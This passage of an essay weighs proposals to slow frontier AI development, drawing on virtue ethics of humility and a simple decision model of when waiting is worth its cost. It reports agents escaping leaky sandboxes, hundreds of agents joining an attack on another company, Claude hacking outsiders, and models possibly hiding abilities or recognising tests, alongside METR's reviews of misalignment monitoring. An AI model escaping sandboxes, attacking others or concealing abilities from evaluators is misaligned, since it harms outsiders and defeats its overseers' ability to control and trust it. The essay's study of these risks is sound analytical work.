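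Even if he is right about the timing, that does not show that Anthropic's own measures are enough. The benefit he describes comes from an extra year or two, while Anthropic has delayed one training run by at least six weeks. His argument supports the coordinated slowdown he proposes much more than it supports Anthropic's measures alone.

### A mean or a midpoint

Aristotle's mean depends on the situation, which here includes how dangerous the systems are, how well developers understand them, and what people lose by waiting. Someone who instead splits the difference between those who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up will have to change position whenever either side changes its demands.

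Amodei places his "middle way" between not building AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly fast. This alone proves little, since almost anyone can describe a worse position on either side of their own. Better evidence is that he changed his mind because AI progress had sped up and agents had misbehaved, not merely because his critics had moved. He also writes in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Someone committed to the midpoint could never agree to that, because stopping is one of the extremes, but someone seeking the mean could, since the mean may lie very close to an extreme.

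Pacing has the same structure. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing a speed to suit the circumstances, going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice.

The particular numbers look more like a compromise. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That compares the delay with the gap between rivals, not with the time needed for work on security and alignment. The position of rivals can be relevant, just as the distance to the lifeguard is for the bather in the waves, since a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence over careless ones. But this means the 14-day wait reflects how long Anthropic thinks it can hold back alone without falling too far behind, while the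 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require are closer to what he thinks the danger warrants. His promise to extend the training delay if safety work falls short fits the idea of a mean better, because it makes the length of the delay depend on the work.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has a more basic objection. He says Amodei has to believe that good operations and "a moderate amount of caution" can make the risks acceptable, but asserts this without arguing for it. Aristotle thought that some acts, such as theft and murder, have no mean, because there is no right time or right amount for them. If building systems far more capable than people is at present such an act, it is wrong at any speed, including a moderate one. Amodei's "middle way" therefore rests on his belief that developers can build these systems safely.

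### How other developers responded

The heads of several rival companies agreed with the first essay within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

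In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) is suspicious of this agreement because slowing frontier development protects the companies already leading it. Amodei does write that frontier developers need not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. A company can benefit from a policy that is also right, but its support for the policy is then weak evidence of good character, and the sacrifices it makes are better evidence.

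In September, OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, according to Gibson. It also delayed training its most powerful models after the internal model gained access to the internet. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this second delay was a response to a known failure.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Like Amodei, they think it is imperative to keep building more capable AI. He would limit how quickly each model can help produce the next, while they would limit how far superintelligence may surpass people and require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limit on superintelligence would "evolve", which Downes (2026) calls a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism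 of the evolving limit, which could rise as fast as the models improve, but it is less fair to the thresholds, which could hold a company back if someone independent judged whether its safeguards were sufficient.

Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Hassabis endorsed pacing in September. But Constantin reported that on 29 November, the day before the two essays appeared, the company credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants the law to slow.

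## The cases for stopping and for keeping up the pace

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how advanced AI might develop, replied the next day that developers should pause as soon as possible. Donald Trump's administration and several prominent technologists also disagree with Amodei, but because they see no good case for slowing down.

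### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

People were asking AI companies to stop well before 2026. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The pause should be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write protocols that made new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody would have to give up existing models, and the signatories looked forward to "a long AI summer" in which society would enjoy and adapt to those models.

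No leading company paused. Philosophers discussing the letter at Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, had already raised doubts. Cecil Burrow thought the regulators, audits and liability rules the letter called for would take six years rather than six months to create. Andrew Sepielli worried that only the more conscientious developers would comply, leaving the least conscientious ahead.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute published in October 2025, set conditions instead of a fixed period. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. Unlike a six-month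 pause, it could not expire before anyone had learned enough to build such systems safely. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or which training runs count as developing superintelligence, so a company could keep training larger models and maintain that none of them is superintelligent.

### The AI Futures Project's case for stopping

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed proposal in July 2026, presenting its long-term plan as a scenario called *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* predicts that companies will build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. It argues that if the race continues, nobody will keep effective control of these systems, because the industry is relying on working out how to control them as it goes along.

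Even if a company aligned its systems, so that they pursued the goals it intended, a handful of people, or perhaps one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The authors suspect that the heads of the leading companies know this and carry on because each thinks he is the lesser evil. The authors accept that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but will not recommend a course that they think could easily end in extinction or dictatorship.

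In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side can destroy the other's AI computers, which gives both a reason to keep the agreement. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Larsen (2026), one of its authors, wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* the day after the scenario was published that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

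Lifland, another co-author, applied the plan to the present in his reply to Amodei on 1 December. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down as well.

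Lifland thinks the slowdown has to last many years because he wants developers to have high confidence in their methods before they build anything that could threaten human survival. He does not believe they are a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI speeds up the research, and he calls the companies' plans for using AI in this research "nebulous". The American lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks necessary, so he concludes that the United States probably cannot make the risk very small alone.

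He and Amodei disagree partly about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. They may also disagree about how much proof is enough. A developer that accepts a method that will probably work can stop waiting sooner than one that wants near certainty. The usual argument for the stricter standard is that developers learn from failures only if they can still correct them. When a method fails on today's models, researchers can study the failure, but if it failed on a system able to resist correction, they might not get a second attempt.

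The plan is weakest during negotiations. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms took two and a half years to negotiate, and CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be harder to agree on than the Cold War treaties were. China could catch up during the talks, and so would have a reason to prolong them. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. Lifland's fallback would limit this loss only if someone in Washington recognised in time that the talks had failed.

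The virtue-based case for stopping starts from humility. For Vallor, humility means giving up blind faith that technology leads to mastery, and a company that expects to discover how to control superintelligence while building it seems to have kept some of that faith. Stopping would also take courage. Whoever ordered the pause would give up a lead that many people think is vital, and would take the blame for every benefit the pause delayed.

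### What the smaller measures would achieve

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI will automate AI research to estimate how much Anthropic's measures, and the waiting period Amodei wants the law to require, would delay later systems. The figures are medians, and he says those for the legal waiting period in particular are highly uncertain.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
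|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining one model | Research and development continue meanwhile | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones | The wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | It starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

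The six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days, largely because the researchers keep testing ideas and writing code with the models they already have. The postponed run can then start from better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The 14-day wait, though shorter, causes a longer delay, presumably because it applies to each new model. But his figure assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

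These numbers help explain why the AI Futures Project wants to pause research and development, not only large training runs. They also cast doubt on the 2023 letter's method, since a six-month halt to training while research continued might have delayed later systems by much less than six months. The effect would have been different in 2023, though, when AI contributed far less to the research.

Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and security, and six weeks may be enough for some of that, so Lifland's estimate is less damaging to Anthropic than it first appears. But it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the delay gives governments and the rest of the industry more time.

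### Rivals and specific dangers

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The argument is that a slowdown restrains only the countries that take part, and a rival that keeps going may set the terms for everyone. Beijing's first response to Amodei's proposal gave this some support. China denounced the proposal as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook" (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

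The administration accepts some restraint. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Trump insists he is not downplaying the risk. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that in June the White House banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told companies frightened by their own unreleased models that he would support them in slowing down, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

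This could support a reasonable policy in which the government acts against a specific danger once someone has identified it, companies hold back whatever worries them, and nobody tries to set the speed of the whole field. The policy works for a fault like the one in June, which officials could describe and a company could fix in weeks. It works much less well for the danger Lifland describes, because a government that waits until it has identified an uncontrollable system may act too late. It also requires legal powers that officials can use quickly. In June they had to use export control law, because the United States had no safety law specific to AI.

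### Doubts about the predicted harms

Many opponents of a slowdown doubt that the danger exists. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who now has his own company, AMI Labs, told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which developers test software (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). If the sandboxes were at fault, developers can build better ones without stopping model training.

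LeCun's explanation covers how the agents got out, but not why some 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company once they could. How long better sandboxes would hold also matters, because the agents inside them are becoming better at hacking.

Other sceptics doubt that AI will improve itself as fast as the AI Futures Project expects. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. Lambert, who has helped to build open models, gives a reason in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that within a few years AI will surpass people at the engineering side of AI research, such as running experiments across thousands of chips. He expects this to let researchers try out ideas much more easily, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature", because good ideas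 will then be the scarce resource.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence differently. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", at which AI makes capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. After reading METR's November report on the company, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had already reached the threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

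The doubling is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but Lambert expects that too. He disagrees with Cotra's extrapolation about whether research will keep getting faster once AI has taken over most of the engineering. Recent mathematics counts somewhat against him. Six weeks after he wrote, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, and such a proof takes more than diligent engineering. However, ideas in mathematics are easy to check, while testing an idea about how to train a frontier model may need weeks of computation, so progress in mathematics may not carry over to AI research.

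Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, wonders in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) whether people arguing about AI safety should focus on whether one will happen. Some dangers do not depend on the answer. For example, the botnet that Amodei fears would need agents somewhat better than those of July 2026, which steady progress could produce.

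### Benefits and power

The other reasons for keeping up the pace would hold even if the danger were real, because slowing down has drawbacks of its own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) recalls that Vance, the vice president, compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution, and said that in the right hands both were tools for "liberty and prosperity".

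Neither man estimated the harm from delay, but Amodei's own forecast about curing diseases implies that people would die because of it. Caution has held back medicine before. In 1979, after several children in a small vaccine trial developed rheumatic fever, American regulators barred strep A bacteria and their derivatives from vaccines. They kept the rule until 2005, although by then strep A was killing about half a million people a year. The victims could not complain about the rule because they did not know that a different one might have saved them. Nobody can be sure that it would have, since there was still no licensed vaccine nearly twenty years after the rule ended.

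The signatories of the 2023 letter answered this by saying that people could go on benefiting from existing models during a pause. The strength of that answer depends on what existing models can do. A pause at the frontier would lead to few extra deaths if today's systems could find most of the cures given enough laboratories and clinical trials, but to many if the cures need systems that nobody has built.

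Opponents also fear that slowing down would concentrate power. Sacks said the September proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. Licences and inspections might also shut out independent developers, many of whom publish their models' weights, by leaving only a few approved companies able to build powerful systems. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most of these developers for now but would apply to an open project that caught up.

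Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI through open and decentralised projects, opposes a slowdown even though he accepts that developers are proceeding without enough care and that the risks are real. He rejects the idea that safety means getting AGI into the right hands. He says that people, companies and nations can become grandiose and self-protective under pressure, and admits that he has too, so he would not trust any group that proposed to hold the technology on everyone's behalf. Vance opposes the same slowdown for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks there are right hands and wants the United States to be among them.

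Fear of concentrated power is not in itself a reason to go faster. *AI 2040* expresses the same fear, and its plan slows development partly so that dozens of companies can catch up. Racing could produce a single winner, just as licensing could. A plan that publishes all research would address much of Goertzel's concern, though it would also give that research to people who might misuse it.

Thompson (2026), a business analyst, comes closest to making the case for keeping up the pace explicitly in terms of virtue. In *Frontier Overhangs*, he rejects the premise of the slowdown because of "doubt in our ability to foresee the future" and "faith in humanity figuring things out along the way". If this leads to disaster, he is content with New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die". He also objects to counting everyone who might ever exist, because he thinks doing so makes freedom and innovation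 impossible. Like Vallor's objection to longtermism, this objection does not address Lifland's fear of losing control within a few years.

Thompson's doubt about forecasts resembles what Vallor calls humility, and his readiness to go on without them resembles what she calls courage, which includes hope as well as fear. People acquire practical wisdom through experience, so someone on his side could add that they will learn to live with advanced AI only by living with it. But Vallor asks for intelligent hope, and she would want to know the reasons for Thompson's faith. Past success with new technologies is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence when a technology might remove the chance to correct mistakes.

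### Going slower to get further

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, should favour pacing because slower development can bring faster lasting progress. Rao thus disagrees with everyone discussed so far, who treat caution and progress as a trade-off. His slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a soldiers' saying about handling weapons, where someone who hurries fumbles and has to start again.

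In 1999, eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had broken their own safety rules, regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials, and the whole field took years to recover. A few weeks' more care might have saved his life and a decade of progress. An AI developer that caused a serious disaster could expect a similar reaction, which would also hurt its careful competitors.

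Huang and Amodei may therefore share an interest in some kinds of delay. Time spent securing weights, testing a model or repairing its faults can prevent a later setback, but waiting for a rival to agree may not. Rao's argument would not satisfy Lifland, or anyone else who thinks developers are heading for a system that nobody can control, because smoother progress would still lead to that system.

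### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what people would learn by waiting. Lifland expects years of work on alignment to produce knowledge that developers cannot safely get by building first. Thompson expects people to learn as they go, and Amodei thinks they need both fairly capable models to study and time to study them. If nothing useful happens during a pause, it only delays both the danger and the benefits.

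The parties also differ over who bears the danger. A company that races puts people at risk without their consent, and a government that stops the race may, also without consent, let patients die whom faster progress could have saved. Thompson can accept "Live Free or Die" for himself, but a decision about the pace of AI makes that choice for everyone.

People also disagree about whose judgement to trust. Lifland would rather trust a government than the companies to weigh the risks of the companies' own work, Sacks would leave the decision to slow down with each company, and Goertzel distrusts anyone who claims to be the right guardian. Outsiders cannot simply defer to the experts, because experts such as LeCun and Bengio disagree. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) warns against dismissing those who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans,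 since many of them are very well informed. He still leaves room for responsible scepticism about how fast and how far AI will change the world, and the right pace of development depends on both.

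## Humility: whether not knowing is a reason to wait

Lifland and Thompson both start from what people do not know, but Lifland concludes that developers should stop and Thompson concludes that they should carry on. Each could claim to be humble. Ignorance alone does not support either conclusion, so anyone who thinks humility favours waiting has to explain why.

### The argument from hubris

Critics of ambitious technologies often accuse the people who build them of hubris, or of playing God. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), a book about genetic enhancement, the philosopher Michael Sandel made a version of this charge that does not depend on religion. He objected that parents who engineer their children's talents show a drive to master what they should accept as a gift. That drive worried him more than the risk of accidents, and he would still object if the procedure were perfectly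 safe.

Vallor discusses the argument from hubris in chapter 10 of *Technology and the Virtues*, which is about technologies such as genome editing and brain-computer interfaces. According to Huff's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she observes that people tend to treat enhancement as a matter of freedom and asks, as Nietzsche did, what they want to be free for. She thinks they need a much better idea of their goals before they can choose wisely among the means.

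Someone who accuses AI developers of hubris may mean that they want a mastery over nature that nobody ought to want. Delay does not help with that, because a company that waits six months and then builds the same system for the same purpose is as hubristic as before. The accusation is then a reason to abandon the project or change its purpose. But the accuser may mean only that developers think they know more than they do. This reading is closer to Vallor's definition of humility, which includes a warning against blind faith that technology leads to mastery. In that case delay might help, if developers use it to find out what they do not know.

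Vallor's question about goals suggests another use for delay. A pause could give people time to decide what they want from AI, which they can't learn by testing a model. But they could start deliberating today, without a pause. The pause matters only if developers would otherwise settle the question first, for instance by making people dependent on systems they would not have chosen.

### Owning a limitation

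Vallor's definition concerns the limits of human knowledge in general, whereas *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) focuses on the limits of a particular person. It defines intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes, unreliable methods and faults of character such as jumping to conclusions.

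A person who is attentive to her limitations thinks of them when they matter, but not all the time. Humility is a mean between arrogance and servility, because arrogant people overlook their limitations and servile people see hardly anything else. A developer would be servile in this sense if it never released anything because it could always think of one more test.

Owning a limitation takes more than noticing it. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a department chair who becomes an associate dean, knows that he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically, and blames his staff or the recession. Someone who owned the weakness would accept that it caused the overspending and admit this to others when appropriate. She would care about the weakness and regret it, without becoming hostile when people pointed it out. She would also draw conclusions more hesitantly, look for more information and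 consider contrary evidence fairly.

This account requires more of a developer than Vallor's definition does. An executive can easily say that nobody foresees the effects of AI, because everyone shares that ignorance, but it is harder to say that the company's own model or tests were at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The configuration may well have been faulty, but the letter resembles the dean's appeal to the recession. Anthropic later retreated from it, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, which is closer to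 owning the mistake.

Motives matter in this account too. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a greedy manager who acquires all the habits of humility because his firm rewards them. They allow that he is humble, but deny that his humility is an intellectual virtue, because he wants promotion rather than truth. A company might similarly publish its failures to win customers' trust. The information would be just as useful to outsiders, but they could not count on getting it once customers stopped rewarding candour.

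Even sincere people find it hard to admit ignorance where colleagues admire certainty. In *AI's Humility Problem*, Graeff (2026) draws partly on his time at the MIT Media Lab to argue that many computing environments have rewarded "anti-humble performances of speed, certainty, and mastery". In a company like that, executives will not hear about every limitation. Graeff also argues that generative AI lets people use knowledge beyond their own without showing them where their understanding ends. Researchers who rely on models in their work could therefore overlook their own limitations.

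Critics have objected that defining humility as owning one's limitations leaves out qualities we expect humble people to show toward others, such as being respectful and not domineering. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, replies that some of these qualities belong to other virtues, and that owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people. It clearly does for a developer, because outsiders will notice some of its blind spots before its staff do.

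Humility alone does not justify waiting. A humble person looks for more information, so she has a reason to wait if looking takes time. But Whitcomb and colleagues add that the right response to a limitation depends on circumstances. Someone young and able might try to overcome it, while someone old and feeble might do better to accept it. If no amount of waiting would remove a developer's ignorance, the developer has to choose between going ahead and giving up, and waiting only postpones the choice.

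Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy, applied the idea of humility to methods of government in her article "Technologies of Humility" (2003). She classed risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis among the "technologies of hubris", because experts who use them neglect what they cannot measure and present political choices as technical ones. She wanted officials to keep using these methods but also ask how people came to frame the problem as they did, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how people can learn from experience. She was cautious about learning, because the same experience often supports several interpretations. More time and more data may therefore leave people disagreeing as much as before.

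### Ignorance of benefits and rivals

A developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous also does not know how much good the model would do, or what rivals will do if it waits. If it waits three months, the world may lose nothing, or may get a cancer treatment three months late. A rival may use the time to release something worse, or may wait too. If uncertainty about harms is a reason to wait, uncertainty about benefits and about what rivals will do looks like a reason not to.

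When a developer doesn't know what a release will do, the fact that it can't be undone can be a decisive reason to wait. A developer that holds a model back can usually release it later, but one that publishes the weights can never take them back. Delay can cause permanent losses too. A patient who dies during the delay cannot benefit from the model, and a careful company that loses its lead may not regain it. Supporters of waiting therefore have to compare the permanent losses on both sides.

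David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they cannot predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which refineries and car makers had come to rely on.

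A pause in sales of leaded petrol in the 1920s failed because it was too short to reveal a harm that built up over years, and because little independent research followed it. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from exposure to the lead additive, and the following year its manufacturer suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee had about seven months, in which it examined some 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use over many years might give a different result, and asked for more research at public expense. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government did not fund the research, and for some forty years the industry paid for most studies of the additive's effects on health. The United States did not complete its ban on leaded petrol for cars until 1996.

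Collingridge wanted people to keep their decisions easy to correct rather than try harder to forecast. That meant preferring options they could easily reverse and watching for mistakes. An AI developer that took his advice would offer a model through its own computers before publishing the weights, and to a few users before everyone. It would do most of its waiting just before the steps it could not reverse. The advice is less useful for a system that can resist correction.

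### When waiting is worth the cost

In their 1974 paper "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility", the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when irreversibility is a reason to hold back, using the example of whether to develop a wild area. People cannot restore the area once they develop it, but if they preserve it, they can still develop it later, when they may know more about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives preservation additional value, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk. The value comes from being able to act on what one learns later, so it disappears if one will learn nothing.

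A simple test for AI developers follows from the same idea. Suppose a developer can either release a model now, or wait for a time and then release it unless a danger has come to light. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the model is dangerous;
- *d*, the chance that waiting reveals the danger, if there is one;
- *L*, the irreversible loss from releasing a dangerous model;
- *c*, the benefit lost by delaying a safe model;
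- *q*, the added chance of the same loss because a rival gets ahead during the wait.

If the developer releases the model now, the expected loss is *pL*. If it waits, it avoids the loss only when it discovers the danger, so an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L* remains. It also gives up the benefit *c* if the model was safe, which costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and it accepts an added expected loss of *qL* from the rival. Waiting is better when

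*pL* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*c* + *qL*,

which simplifies to

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *qL*.

The left side is the loss that waiting prevents on average, and the right side is what waiting costs.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose the chance of danger is 2 per cent (*p* = 0.02) and waiting has an even chance of revealing it (*d* = 0.5), and ignore rivals (*q* = 0). Set the benefit lost by delay at 1, so that *L* is a multiple of it. Waiting is then better if 0.01*L* exceeds 0.98, that is, if *L* exceeds 98. If the wait lasts a month, *L* must be greater than the good that a safe model would do in 98 months, or about eight years.

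If waiting instead has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the danger (*d* = 0.05), *L* must exceed 980, or about 82 years of benefits. The model is as dangerous as before and the developer is no better informed, but waiting is ten times harder to justify only because the developer is less likely to learn anything by waiting.

Rivals change the result again. The table keeps *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 1, and its figures are equally illustrative.

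| Chance that waiting reveals the danger (*d*) | Added chance of the loss through a rival (*q*) | Waiting is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 980 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | no value is high enough |

When *L* is very large, as it would be if people permanently lost control of AI, the benefit lost by delay hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether *pd* exceeds *q*. In the bottom row *pd* is only 0.001, so waiting adds more risk through the rival than it removes. A worse catastrophe would not strengthen the case for waiting there, because the rival could cause it too.

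That result depends on the losses being the same. If the rival would take only market share or military advantage, while the developer's own model might permanently end human control, *qL* overstates the expected loss from waiting. Waiting could also make *q* negative by persuading the rival to wait, as Lifland hopes an American pause would persuade China. Waiting could then be worthwhile even if the developer learned nothing, though for strategic reasons rather than out of humility.

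The test leaves out other things, including false alarms about safe models, the risk that one of several developers misjudges, and the option of never releasing the model. That last option matters most when the wait turns up nothing, because the chance that the model is dangerous is then *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If *p* is 2 per cent, this chance is about 1 per cent when *d* is 0.5, but still 1.9 per cent when *d* is 0.05. A developer that found a 2 per cent chance unacceptable should find 1.9 per cent unacceptable too.

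Humility is therefore a reason to wait only if people learn something by waiting, and how much they learn depends partly on how they use the time. Amodei's claim that researchers could have done little with a pause in 2023 implies that *d* was then close to zero. Anthropic at least sets aside its 14-day wait for safety and security work. Two weeks may still be too short to reveal faults that appear only after long use, as seven months was for lead.

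Some knowledge about a model comes only from using it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

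Nobody could have gathered the evidence about public use without releasing the model. Where use is the main source of knowledge, developers learn more from a small release they can withdraw than from waiting. But this approach is safe only for learning about dangers that cause minor harm before they cause major harm.

### Whether opacity rules out numbers

Vallor argues that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the effects of new technologies, so she might call *p* = 0.02 a guess that looks like knowledge. Jasanoff could add that the test covers only dangers someone has already thought of, and that *L* and *c* hide disagreements about whose losses and benefits count. Both criticisms are fair. A company that put such figures in a report and treated the matter as settled would show the false confidence that humility should prevent.

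The main conclusions, however, do not depend on the figures. Waiting in order to learn is pointless if *d* is zero, whatever the other values are. A person who refuses to use numbers but says "we should wait, because we do not know" still assumes that waiting will teach her enough to justify the delay. Writing the assumption down lets other people question it.

She can also try a range of values. If *d* is 0.5 and there is no rival, *L* must exceed about 2,000 when the chance of danger is one in a thousand, but only 18 when it is one in ten. If she is sure that the loss would be at least 10,000 times the cost of delay, she can favour waiting even without knowing the chance of danger to within a factor of a hundred. If she thinks the loss might be 200 times the cost, her answer depends on the chance of danger, which she does not know. It would be foolish to let the test decide a close case,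 such as one where *L* must exceed 98 and she guesses that it is 120.

American Scientist's *The Obligation to Act* (2021) treats the opacity Vallor describes as a reason for engineers to be as alert as possible to the consequences of their work. Rough figures can help them stay alert if people keep revising them. Opacity also comes in degrees, and *d* may be easier to estimate than the distant effects Vallor has in mind, because researchers can gather evidence about whether a particular team would find a particular fault in three months.

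### Whether Anthropic would have found a danger

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. One section covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects their behaviour in every context. It thinks its safeguards, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would probably prevent a catastrophe from faults that it knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

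Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might hide more ability than it believes, or recognise tests more often than it thinks. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger. Faults that appear only in some contexts might be harder to find, and do more harm, than it expects. In Whitcomb's terms, the company is attentive to its limitations, but to own them it would also have to let them affect its decisions.

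In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

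Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

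In terms of the test, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the danger was small but doubted that *d* was high. A smoke alarm's silence in a house that isn't on fire is little evidence that the alarm works. The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable, and detection may not improve as quickly. Their agreement that July's models posed little danger is therefore poor support for going ahead with much stronger ones.

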